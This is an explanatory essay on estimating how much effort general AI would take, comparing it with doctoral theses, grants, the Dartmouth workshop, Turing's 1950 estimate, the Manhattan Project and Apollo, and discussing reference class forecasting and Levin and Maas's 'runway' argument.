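# Estimating the effort needed to build general AI by comparison with past projects

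## What it means to estimate effort by comparison

General AI (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Nobody knows how much work it takes to build them, so forecasters have estimated it by comparing the job with work whose size they know: a doctoral thesis, a research grant, a large software system, or a state programme such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which landed people on the Moon.

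In all of these comparisons, the forecaster takes a past project, argues that general AI resembles it in whatever determined how much effort it took, and uses that effort as the estimate, perhaps multiplied to account for the ways in which general AI looks harder. Most of the risk of error comes from the claim of resemblance. A wartime weapons programme takes more than ten thousand times as much effort as a thesis, so a forecaster who picks the wrong comparison will be far off.

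### Effort, money and dates

The effort needed to build general AI is different from how much a society would pay for it and from when it will arrive, and any one of these can easily change without the others. People often answer the question about effort with facts about the other two.

The difficulty of a problem, D, is the total effort after which somebody has solved it. D does not depend on anyone's budget. A government could offer to pay for a million researcher-years (a researcher-year is one researcher working for one year) on a problem that needs ten thousand, or on one that needs a billion. The offer is evidence of how much the government wants the result, but it is hardly evidence about D.

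The date depends on D and on the pace of the work. If D is 10,000 researcher-years, R researchers need D/R years, so 500 would finish in 20 years and 5,000 in two. This assumes the work splits cleanly among ten times as many people. Forecasters use the term "surface area" for how far a problem can be split into parts that people can work on at once. If each step depends on the result of the last, the extra 4,500 researchers would mostly sit idle, and the project may take close to 20 years however much funding it gets.

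Someone who calls general AI "a Manhattan Project" could mean that it needs as much work as the original did, that it deserves as much money, or that a crash programme would finish it about as fast. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

### The units, and what conversion loses

Researcher-years come closest to D, because they count people thinking about the problem. (A person-year is the same unit for any kind of worker.) But they leave out equipment, which AI research uses heavily. Dollars cover both people and machines. Share of GDP (a country's yearly output) better measures the burden of the spending: $30 billion is 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy and 1% of a $3 trillion one. Computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train and run a system, matters because its price has fallen so far that the same number of dollars buys much more of it a decade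 later.

Converting between these units loses information. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had an appropriation of about $9.06 billion and estimated that it directly supported 357,600 people. That is roughly $25,000 per person, far too little to employ a full-time researcher. The count includes students, trainees and teachers, regardless of how much of the year each person worked. If we assume, for illustration, that a full-time researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, the same budget converts to about 45,000 researcher-years. This is about an eighth of the NSF's count, and it also includes money spent on instruments and facilities as if it had paid salaries. A reader who has only the 45,000 figure can't work out how many people there were, how skilled they were, or what they had to work with.

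Despite that warning, a rough scale of project sizes is still useful, and its smallest unit can be a doctorate. The median American doctorate of 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.3 years from the start of graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics in *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. In computer and information sciences the figures were 5.6 and 7.0 years. These are calendar years, which include time spent on courses and teaching but leave out the supervisor's time, so five researcher-years is a fair round number for a doctorate.

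The amount of effort a grant funds varies considerably. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) reports an average of $606,438 in fiscal year 2024 for R01-equivalent awards, its standard research project grants. It normally pays these grants out year by year. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* assumes that grants last four years in its simple model of the agency's budget. A grant of that length would total about $2.4 million, or 12 researcher-years at the $200,000 assumed above. For the NSF, Monmouth University cites an average award of $260,362 from the foundation's 2025 financial report but doesn't say what period it covers. The grant would fund little more than one researcher-year if that sum is the total, or about five if it covers one year of four.

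| Work | Rough size in person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Doctoral thesis | about 5 |
| Research grant | 1 to 12 |
| Large software system | thousands |
| Wartime programme | 100,000 or more |

The software and wartime rungs are orders of magnitude for orientation, and a particular system or programme can sit well away from them.

### Analogy and reference class

An analogy compares the new case with one or a few past cases that the forecaster picks because they resemble it. For example, a forecaster might say that general AI is like the atomic bomb because both need a large team once the science is ready. A reference class is a set of past cases that all satisfy a stated rule, and the forecaster uses how often each outcome occurred among them to estimate its probability in the new case. For example, a forecaster might say that half of 355 rail projects overran their budgets by 19% or less, so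 a new railway has about an even chance of doing the same.

A reference class gives a spread of outcomes as well as a typical one, and anyone who accepts the rule for choosing its cases can check the count. An analogy gives a single number, and a critic who prefers a different case will get a different number. But unlike a frequency from a reference class, a good analogy comes with a reason why the past project was as large as it was, and people can debate whether that reason still applies.

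Forecasters value reference classes largely because of *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky for the US Defense Department's research agency. It separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. In planning, this leads to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their projects will take even when they remember their own earlier projects running late.

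Part of the explanation is that many small risks combine into a large one. A building opens on time only if every delivery arrives, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A planner who goes through the schedule item by item misses this combined risk.

Forecasting from the details of the case is called the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 more months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how comparable teams had done. He said that about 40% had given up, and that those he could recall finishing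 had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess but had not used it. The team finished eight years later.

### How the method produces a number

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure with five steps: choose a reference class, assess its distribution of outcomes, make an intuitive estimate, assess how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then correct the estimate. The correction is a short formula:

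corrected estimate = m + ρ(x − m)

Here m is the average of the class, x is the intuitive estimate, and ρ is the correlation between past estimates and past outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and the average for its category is 4,000. He believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A forecaster with no skill has a ρ of zero and should answer with the class average.

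Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, cut the procedure down to three steps, and this version goes by the name of reference class forecasting:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

He first applied the method for the UK Department for Transport. In a class of 172 finished roads, 80% had cost at most 32% more than estimated. The department can use this record to budget for a new road without predicting what might go wrong with it. If it accepts a 20% risk of going over budget, a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. If it accepts a 50% risk, the budget is £115 million.

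The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) repeated the exercise with 977 roads. The 80% point moved from 32% to 47%, so the same road would now get £147 million. Enlarging the class caused this change, which is fairly large for such an ordinary kind of project.

There is decent evidence that the method beats its rivals, but less than its reputation suggests. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. The 2020 update cites later support, including a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, where reference classes gave better cost forecasts than conventional methods, and two studies of British offshore wind farms with samples of nine and ten. According to the update, the method does better only if the project resembles the class, the project is large enough, and the class has enough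 members, with twenty to thirty similar projects being enough in practice.

Even among rail projects, the estimate depends on which ones are used for comparison. The average cost overrun for rail was 44.7% in Flyvbjerg's 2006 figures. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) reports 10.6% for the Netherlands, perhaps partly because Dutch rail projects are mainly heavy rail, while the worldwide data include light rail, which tends to overrun by much more. A planner could defend either class, but would multiply the cost estimate by 1.11 using the Dutch figure and by 1.45 using the worldwide one, a difference of about 30%. For general AI, choosing a wartime programme rather than a thesis as the model changes the estimate more than ten-thousandfold.

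### What general AI lacks

Reference class forecasting needs many finished cases, a stated rule for which cases belong, and an outcome measured the same way each time. For example, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. It divides each project's actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. The average overrun is 1% for solar power, 15% for roads, 73% for IT and 120% for nuclear power.

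General AI has no agreed finished case, so there is no class of past cases to compare it with. Kahneman and Tversky called such problems "essentially unique", gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example, and said that the expert must then rely on singular information alone, meaning information about the particular case. Their formula moves an intuitive estimate toward the class average, m, and moves it further when the forecaster's predictive accuracy, ρ, is low. Without a class there is no m, so a forecaster with a low ρ cannot correct the estimate this way.

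They suggested comparing development projects in different technologies by percentage overrun, which is easier than comparing them by cost because overruns depend on how realistic planners are, and planners are much the same everywhere. This works for a nuclear plant but does little for general AI, because an overrun only corrects an estimate that somebody has already made. A guess at the effort needed for general AI might be off by a factor of a thousand, so multiplying it by 1.73 to allow for an overrun barely matters.

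Forecasters can also borrow cases from other fields, and the closest parallel is fusion power. No fusion power plants have been completed, so planners in programmes such as STEP, the British project for a prototype plant, build mixed reference classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport infrastructure. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls this the only pragmatic route at present, but notes that patterns of risk may not transfer from one field to another. Fusion planners also have an advantage over AI forecasters, because they can estimate costs from plant designs and need the borrowed cases only to correct those estimates.

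It is easier to write a rule for which projects belong in the comparison class, such as "technologies that a research field openly pursued for decades". But another reasonable rule will give a different answer, and people dispute which rule to use. Flyvbjerg, a strong advocate of the outside view, grants that choosing the class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes. That limitation matters little for roads, but whether general AI will take unprecedented effort is a large part of what people want to know.

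The measured outcome is in between. A railway opens on a known day, and its accounts record what it cost. Records of research effort are less complete, and they count researchers, grants or dollars, which are hard to convert into one another. It is also harder to say when general AI is finished, since people could disagree about whether a given system can do "virtually any cognitive task". Cost data of this kind also cover only completed projects. Two in five of the curriculum teams never finished, and a reference class of only the teams that did would have put the typical effort at seven to ten years without showing that teams often gave up.

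## The case that a thesis or a single grant could be enough

Some AI researchers think that general AI needs only a few more ideas and not much code, so one person or a small team could develop it. If they are right, the project would be near the small end of the scale, at about five researcher-years for a thesis or up to twelve for a research grant. Few of them defend those exact figures. They argue that the missing ideas are simple and infer that a small project could be enough to find them.

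### Turing's sixty workers

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest numerical estimates, in 1950. His target was a machine that could do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. This is easier than general AI, since a machine might do well in a short conversation and still be unable to do most jobs.

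He started with memory. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing preferred the low end, and he thought that people use only a small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, which is half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, and the rest is division:

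- 10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 worker-days
- 1,000,000 worker-days ÷ 365 ≈ 2,700 worker-years
- 2,700 worker-years ÷ 50 years ≈ 55 workers

Turing rounded this to "about sixty workers" for fifty years.

Turing's estimate of sixty workers allows them almost no days off. At 250 working days a year, the job would take 4,000 worker-years, or 80 people over fifty years. Turing also assumed that people would write by hand every digit the machine stores, that they would lose no time coordinating, and that they would know from the start what to write. He explicitly stated a further condition, that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. Programmers who threw away nine-tenths of their work would need 27,000 worker-years. This condition is probably the weakest point in the estimate, because research consists largely of attempts that people throw away.

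Even without any waste, 2,700 worker-years is as much work as a large software system takes, and hundreds of times as much as a thesis. Turing gave the figure as a reason to look for a faster method. He proposed to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed the teaching would take about as much work as a human child's education.

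The modern case for a small project starts from this proposal, but Turing did not estimate how many child machines experimenters would have to try, and the effort required depends on that number. He expected the first ones to be poor. Experimenters would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another, much as evolution does, though he thought they could go faster than evolution because they can trace a weakness to its cause.

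### Dartmouth and the Summer Vision Project

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months at Dartmouth College. That is 20 person-months, or about 1.7 researcher-years, the size of a small grant. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for about $14,000 and got half of it, according to Hertog's (2026) history in the college's alumni magazine.

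The Dartmouth organisers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer, though people often retell this as a plan to build a thinking machine in that time. They believed that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, and that the computers of the day mattered less. Anyone who believes this has reason to think that a small group could make a lot of progress.

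About twenty people attended the Dartmouth workshop over its eight weeks, some for only a few hours. In 2006 McCarthy said it had not produced the breakthrough towards human-level AI he had hoped for. He blamed this partly on receiving only half the money, but more on the participants, who mostly carried on with their own research. The planned two months of joint work by ten people never happened, so the workshop is a poor test of what 1.7 researcher-years can achieve.

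The Dartmouth proposal is a better test of whether experts can tell how big such a job is. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, tried to assess it as a forecast without hindsight and found it reasonable for its time. The organisers had often got useful results from simple models of complex problems, and these problems looked similar. Computers could already do mathematics that few people can do, and nobody had a strong reason to think that understanding English would be much harder. But the forecast was badly wrong, and in 2013 they wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks. Language models have since changed that, after nearly seventy years of work by a whole field.

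Their main lesson was that human concepts are a poor guide to how much effort a task takes to program. People understand sentences easily and have no sense of how much their brains are doing, so they expect the task to be easy to program. A commenter on their post said that the Dartmouth plan looks like an industrial project estimate, with a scope, a headcount and a schedule. The commenter suspected that the organisers had fitted the work to the time and money available, a common mistake in such estimates.

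MIT's Summer Vision Project was almost exactly the same size. Its plan named eleven people, which comes to 1.8 person-years if each worked full time for two months. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) proposed using the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose vision partly because it splits into pieces that people can work on separately. His plan was more careful than the popular story, in which the university set a student to solve computer vision over one summer.

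The program was to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, then name the objects by matching them against a list. In July it had to handle only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August the team would add objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet, and then tools and cups.

The July goal was sensible, but Papert allowed only about a month for the harder step from bricks to cups. Three years later, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) was still describing their laboratory's vision work in detail. Programs could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

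### Why the program might be short

Defenders of the small project can argue that these early groups had computers far too weak for the task. The IBM 701, a leading machine of the 1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory. They can also give three reasons to think that few ideas are still missing.

One argument comes from genetics. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits of information. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 780 megabytes, for the entire body. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, so even at one bit per connection, a full wiring list would be about 16,000 times longer than the genome. The genome must instead hold a much shorter set of rules for growing a brain that then learns from experience. This fits Turing's hope about the child's brain, and it suggests that a program that learns as people do could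 be fairly small.

The argument limits how long the design is, but not how hard it is to find. Anyone can write down a ten-digit safe code in a few seconds, while a thief who tries one code per second might need 317 years to find it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the human brain. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which does a lot of the building, so an engineer would have to supply a replacement for the cell's machinery. Defenders reply, as Turing did, that researchers don't search blindly. They can work out why an attempt failed and study a brain that already works.

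John Carmack, the programmer who co-created the video game *Doom*, said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022 that the code for general AI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, so one person could conceivably write it, unlike a new web browser or operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He also thought researchers had probably already published early versions of these ideas in papers now forgotten.

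If the program has 30,000 lines and a good programmer finishes 20 lines a day, writing it takes 1,500 working days, or about six years, which is roughly the time a thesis takes. This estimate assumes that somebody already knows what the program should be. Carmack's claim leaves out the time needed to find the insights, which is most of what people want to know.

The third reason is that a few people really have made some of the largest advances in AI, on modest equipment. Two cases stand out:

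- In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical settings) to name the objects in photographs. They used two graphics cards made for video games, and training took five to six days. In that year's main competition the right answer was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry.
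- In 2017 eight authors, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They trained their larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The Toronto result is especially good evidence for the defenders because it achieved much of what Papert had wanted from his summer workers. Its network had 60 million adjustable settings, which at the usual 32 bits each would fill the memory of about 26,000 IBM 701s. Perhaps small teams had been the right size all along but lacked good enough machines.

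Some people who work on general AI also give small numbers. In *How big is an AGI*, Pell (2017) asked the developers of OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, how many person-years it would take to implement the outlines of such a system. One of them, Linas Vepstas, answered "some dozens of man-years", which is a handful of large grants. But his figure covered only the next few hurdles, because the later work depended on research that nobody had done yet. He added that the field had seemed to be just a few hurdles away since the 1970s. His answer is a lower bound, and it is more useful than most estimates because he said which work he could not estimate.

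### Failed theses

People remember the theses that worked, but thousands of doctoral students have worked on AI, and most of their ideas led to little. Someone who looks only at the successes will conclude that a breakthrough takes five researcher-years, because they leave out the years spent on ideas that failed.

Counting the unsuccessful theses as well could raise the estimate a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that students have written 50,000 theses on AI at five researcher-years each, and that 25 of them contained an idea that general AI needs. The field then spent 250,000 researcher-years on 25 ideas, or 10,000 per idea. At that rate, six more ideas would take 60,000 researcher-years, which is much closer to a wartime programme than to a thesis, even if each successful thesis took only five.

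Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers, because failed projects left poor records. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, complained in 2006 that AI researchers publish only their successes. Unlike most small projects that fell short, Dartmouth and the Summer Vision Project are still discussed, probably because their members became famous.

One reply from defenders, made by Carmack, is that the field has searched narrowly. He describes a herd mentality in which the large laboratories copy one another's results within a month or two and ignore many other approaches. If so, 50,000 theses might amount to far fewer independent attempts, and a small team trying a different approach would have better odds than the average student. This is plausible, although every student with an unpopular idea could make the same argument.

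The other reply is that the winning project could still be small, however many others fail. This is true, but the difficulty, D, also includes the work of everyone who failed. A lone student could finish the job after the field has spent a million researcher-years on it. The record of small breakthroughs is therefore weak evidence about D, though it is decent evidence about who might make the last discovery.

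### Work that others had already done

Small teams also depend on a great deal of work by others. The Toronto group trained its network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that almost 50,000 online workers had helped to label. Its graphics cards came out of decades of investment in video games, and other researchers had developed its main methods in the 1980s. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, built on several years of work by others on "attention", a way for a network to weigh which words in a text are relevant to one another. The counts of three and eight authors are accurate for the final step, but they leave out nearly everything that made it possible.

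Defenders can reasonably reply that the earlier work is done, and a forecaster wants to know how much is left. If the necessary ideas are already in old papers, as Carmack believes, one person with a library and a rented computer might only have to combine them.

This works only if the next step is the last one, though, and people have often been wrong about that. Vepstas had watched them make this mistake since the 1970s. In 2006, half a century after Dartmouth, McCarthy said that human-level AI still needed new ideas. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), wrote in July 2026 that current methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Other experts think the ideas are already in place. Brockman said in a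 2026 interview that text models are going to reach AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). If people this close to the work can't agree on whether any ideas are missing, an estimate that fewer than six are missing deserves little weight.

Carmack's own search has already outgrown a single grant. His company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in 2022, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*. At $200,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for 100 researcher-years, or about eight large grants, if all of it went on people. In 2025 he had a team of six, according to *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*. They were teaching a robot to play a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, and Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes his focus as problems that were still fundamental and unsolved. Sutton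 was also at Keen until he left in 2026 to start his own laboratory. None of this refutes Carmack, who estimated a 60% chance of initial success by 2030.

### Short programs and long training

A short program can still be very expensive to run. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with largely the same design as the 2017 transformer, using about 14,000 times as much computation as the larger of the original models. The code did not grow nearly as much. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable settings of 16 bits each, or 2.8 trillion bits in total. Writing them by hand at Turing's 1,000 digits a day would have taken almost eight million worker-years. Training replaced that labour with computation, which costs money but adds little to a count of researcher-years.

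So general AI could need about as much thinking as a thesis, but an industrial amount of hardware. Carmack more or less accepts this. He expects his few insights to work together with "GPUs at scale" (many graphics processors), and he guesses that a human-level system would need thousands of them just to run, at perhaps $1,000 an hour at first. A single grant would not cover much running time at that price. Brockman said that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two highest-priority uses.

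Others think the large bills only show how inefficient current methods are. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over the first twenty years of life, which is roughly a third of what an average American home uses in a year. Sutton's new laboratory is aiming for a system that learns continuously on about as much power as the brain uses. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes seriously a scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that quickly becomes far more capable than people. He finds it much more believable than most of his colleagues do, and by his account they rate it somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already disproved. Some months later, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still expected a qualitatively different, brain-like kind of AI.

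The brain is proof that general intelligence can run with modest resources, but not that anyone can discover how on a small budget. One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that neuroscience is a fairly old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. Even if Byrnes is right about what is possible, the search could take a very large effort.

Even Carmack expects the whole job to take more than a small team. His first milestone is a system that learns about as well as a toddler with a serious learning disability. Once somebody has that, he would bring in "an army of engineers", along with cognitive scientists and specialists in child development, to educate it to the level of a useful worker. He thinks success would then be close to certain, but he doesn't estimate how many people it would take.

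## The case for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo

Carmack would call in an "army of engineers" near the end, but other people think the engineering would be most of the job. These people expect researchers to find the missing ideas first, and a huge engineering effort to then turn those ideas into a working system. They estimate the size of that effort from the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

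### How big the two programmes were

Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo for the US Congress. The table combines her figures with Apollo's cost from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the Manhattan Project's workforce from Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), and Apollo's workforce from Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019).

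| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Cost in the peak year, as a share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Time from approval to first success | about 3.5 years | about 8 years |
| Workforce | 125,310 at the peak | about 400,000 |

Some of these numbers depend on what people count. Stine puts Apollo at $19.4 billion, while The Planetary Society includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Stine gives 1946 as the bomb project's peak year, which looks like a mistake. Monthly accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's essay show $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. GDP was roughly $220 billion in both years, so only the 1944 spending comes to 0.4%.

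The difficulty, D, covers only the period up to the first success, so it leaves out some of this money. The same accounts total $1.7 billion through July 1945, the month of the first atomic test. For Apollo, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars.

Person-years are harder to work out, because people kept leaving. At Hanford, where the project made plutonium, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb during the war, and he assumes that the project replaced about 17% of its workforce each month. If 100,000 people still worked there in August 1945, the rest follows:

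- 485,000 hired − 100,000 still employed = 385,000 replacements
- 385,000 ÷ 0.17 per month ≈ 2.3 million person-months
- 2.3 million ÷ 12 ≈ 190,000 person-years

The figure of 100,000 is a guess, but any figure between 80,000 and 125,000 gives a total of 175,000 to 200,000 person-years. The average worker stayed less than five months, so saying that half a million people built the bomb makes the effort sound more than twice as large as it was.

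If Apollo's workforce peaked at 400,000 and averaged half that over eight years, the programme took 1.6 million person-years. That is about $16,000 per person-year, which is plausible for a decade when an American engineer earned a little over $10,000 a year. By this estimate, Apollo took about eight times as much labour as the Manhattan Project. Both programmes peaked at the same share of GDP, but Apollo lasted longer and the economy had grown a lot in between.

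### Counting only scientists and engineers

Most people on the Manhattan Project built or ran factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes about 80% of the spending to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, got 4%, and research and development elsewhere got another 4%.

There are two rough ways to count the researchers. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, so it used no more than 5,000 person-years in the two and a half years before the first test. If labour was instead divided in the same proportions as money, the figure is 8% of 190,000, or about 15,000. Both figures leave out the engineers who designed the plants for industrial contractors, so the true number could be a few times higher, but it is still in the thousands or low tens of thousands. *Engineers behind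 the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) gives a similar impression. It reports that the Army Corps of Engineers employed several thousand technically minded people on the project, and that only about 29% of the soldiers in its main technical detachment had degrees.

The Manhattan Project took more than 100,000 person-years but perhaps only 5,000 to 15,000 researcher-years, which is about the effort needed to build a large software system. A forecaster who says general AI needs "a Manhattan Project" of research could be off by more than a factor of ten just from counting construction workers as researchers.

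Apollo's labour total shrinks less when only scientists and engineers are counted. *Personnel Growth*, a table of NASA staff from the time of Mercury, the agency's first crewed programme, lists 1,514 scientists and engineers among 3,345 people in June 1963, or 45%. The share was surely lower in the contractors' factories, but even if scientists and engineers did only 10% of Apollo's labour, that is 160,000 researcher-years, at least ten times the estimate for the bomb.

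Converting the bomb's size into today's money creates a similar problem. There are at least three ways to do it:

- Adjust the original cost for general inflation, which gives a little over $30 billion.
- Pay for 190,000 person-years at the $200,000 assumed earlier, which gives $38 billion.
- Spend the same share of GDP. The whole project cost about 1% of one year's GDP, which is $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy.

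The last method, matching a past project's share of GDP, is popular in discussions of AI and gives by far the largest answer. $300 billion would pay for 1.5 million researcher-years at $200,000 each, at least a hundred times as many as the Manhattan Project seems to have used. It is therefore a bad way to estimate how much work a second project of equal difficulty would take.

### Surface area and the runway

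Levin and Maas (2020) make the most careful argument for the comparison in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. They define AGI as AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain, and they argue that a time may come when a project the size of the Manhattan Project could finish building it within a few years. They ask how anyone would recognise that time, and they do not claim that it had come when they wrote.

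Their argument starts with surface area, the extent to which people can work on a problem in parallel. They write that in 1932 the US government could have spent 4% or even 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts that teams could work on at the same time, such as separating the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one, working the metals, and shaping the explosives that set off the bomb.

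The Manhattan Project's leaders didn't know which method would work, but they could pay for several, while a small team would have had to pick one. They spent $512 million on a plant that separated uranium by forcing gas through barriers, $478 million on one that used magnets, and $390 million on making plutonium instead. They spent another $27 million on heavy water as a backup, in case the material they had chosen for the plutonium reactors didn't work well.

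Levin and Maas call the stage that physics had reached by 1942 the "runway". At this stage, researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and understand the remaining questions well enough for a massively funded engineering project to answer them. A government can then "sprint", shortening a wait of more than ten years to about 3.5 years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo.

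A simple formula shows why the runway matters so much. Suppose that a project needs S years of steps that must happen in order, plus W researcher-years of work that splits cleanly among R researchers. The time it takes is

T = S + W/R

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 100,000. If 20 years of discoveries must still happen in order, 5,000 researchers need 40 years and 50,000 need 22. If only two years of such discoveries remain, 5,000 researchers need 22 years and 50,000 need four. The extra 45,000 people save 18 years in both cases, but the larger group finishes within a few years only in the second. Since W is the same in both cases, a forecaster can believe the runway exists without knowing how much work remains.

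Levin and Maas consider three possibilities for general AI:

- Researchers are getting closer to the runway but need more basic discoveries first.
- They are already on it, because larger versions of existing systems would be enough.
- There is no runway, because some last discovery will quickly turn existing hardware and software into general AI, and money on this scale never becomes useful.

In 2020 they thought the field was probably still approaching the runway. They thought a runway probably exists because the most comparable projects (the bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics instruments) all needed large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence because they listed only famous large-scale engineering projects. A list of recent advances in AI, by contrast, would include the transformer, which eight authors trained on a single machine.

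Levin and Maas doubted that the field was already on the runway because well-informed people weren't acting as if it were. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a complete engineering plan, and no government seemed to be running a secret project. No AI laboratory had secured billions of dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Private funding has since gone far past that level, so anyone who accepted this argument in 2020 should now think it more likely that the field is on the runway. But Levin and Maas warn that companies can be wrong about this.

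They suggest six signs to watch for. Researchers would have a list of sub-problems that add up to general AI. They could predict how much performance improves with more computation, data and training. Progress would depend more on equipment and less on rare talent. There would be several ways around each obstacle, and experiments would give quick feedback. The best-informed companies and governments would start to behave differently.

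Predictable improvement is probably the easiest of these signs to misread. A laboratory might know exactly how much each extra billion dollars will raise its next system's test scores without knowing which score corresponds to general AI. Engineers in 1942 could similarly estimate how much uranium a larger plant would produce, but they also had a rough idea of how much a bomb needed.

The comparison is most convincing if larger versions of existing systems are enough to produce general AI. As with the bomb, a fairly small group would do the design and an enormous sum would go to industrial plant, with data centres in place of Oak Ridge and Hanford. The comparison could hold even if AI research never employs 125,000 people.

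### Difficulty and willingness to pay

Levin and Maas take their budget from the peak years of the two programmes. The 0.4% of GDP came to about $80 billion a year when they wrote, and they contrast it with what governments pay for large scientific projects:

| Project | Cost per year | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves | under $33 million | 19 years |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
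| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | $475 million | about 10 years |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | just under $2 billion | 12 years |

They attribute the gap to what was at stake. Governments believed that the bomb and the Moon landing mattered for their power in the world, and nobody thinks that about gravitational waves. They argue that a government that understood what general AI could do would pay for it at the rate it paid for the bomb. The United States, they note, expects to spend around $16 billion a year for sixty years on a single fighter aircraft, the F-35.

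This is a reasonable argument about money, but it isn't evidence about D. Levin and Maas grant that the scientific projects are arguably comparable to the bomb as pure engineering. If so, projects of similar difficulty can cost very different shares of GDP, and a forecaster can't infer the difficulty from the share. At just under $2 billion a year, twelve years of ITER comes to about $24 billion, which is fairly close to what the bomb cost after adjusting for inflation. ITER looks small next to the bomb only because several rich countries are splitting the cost and spreading it over many years.

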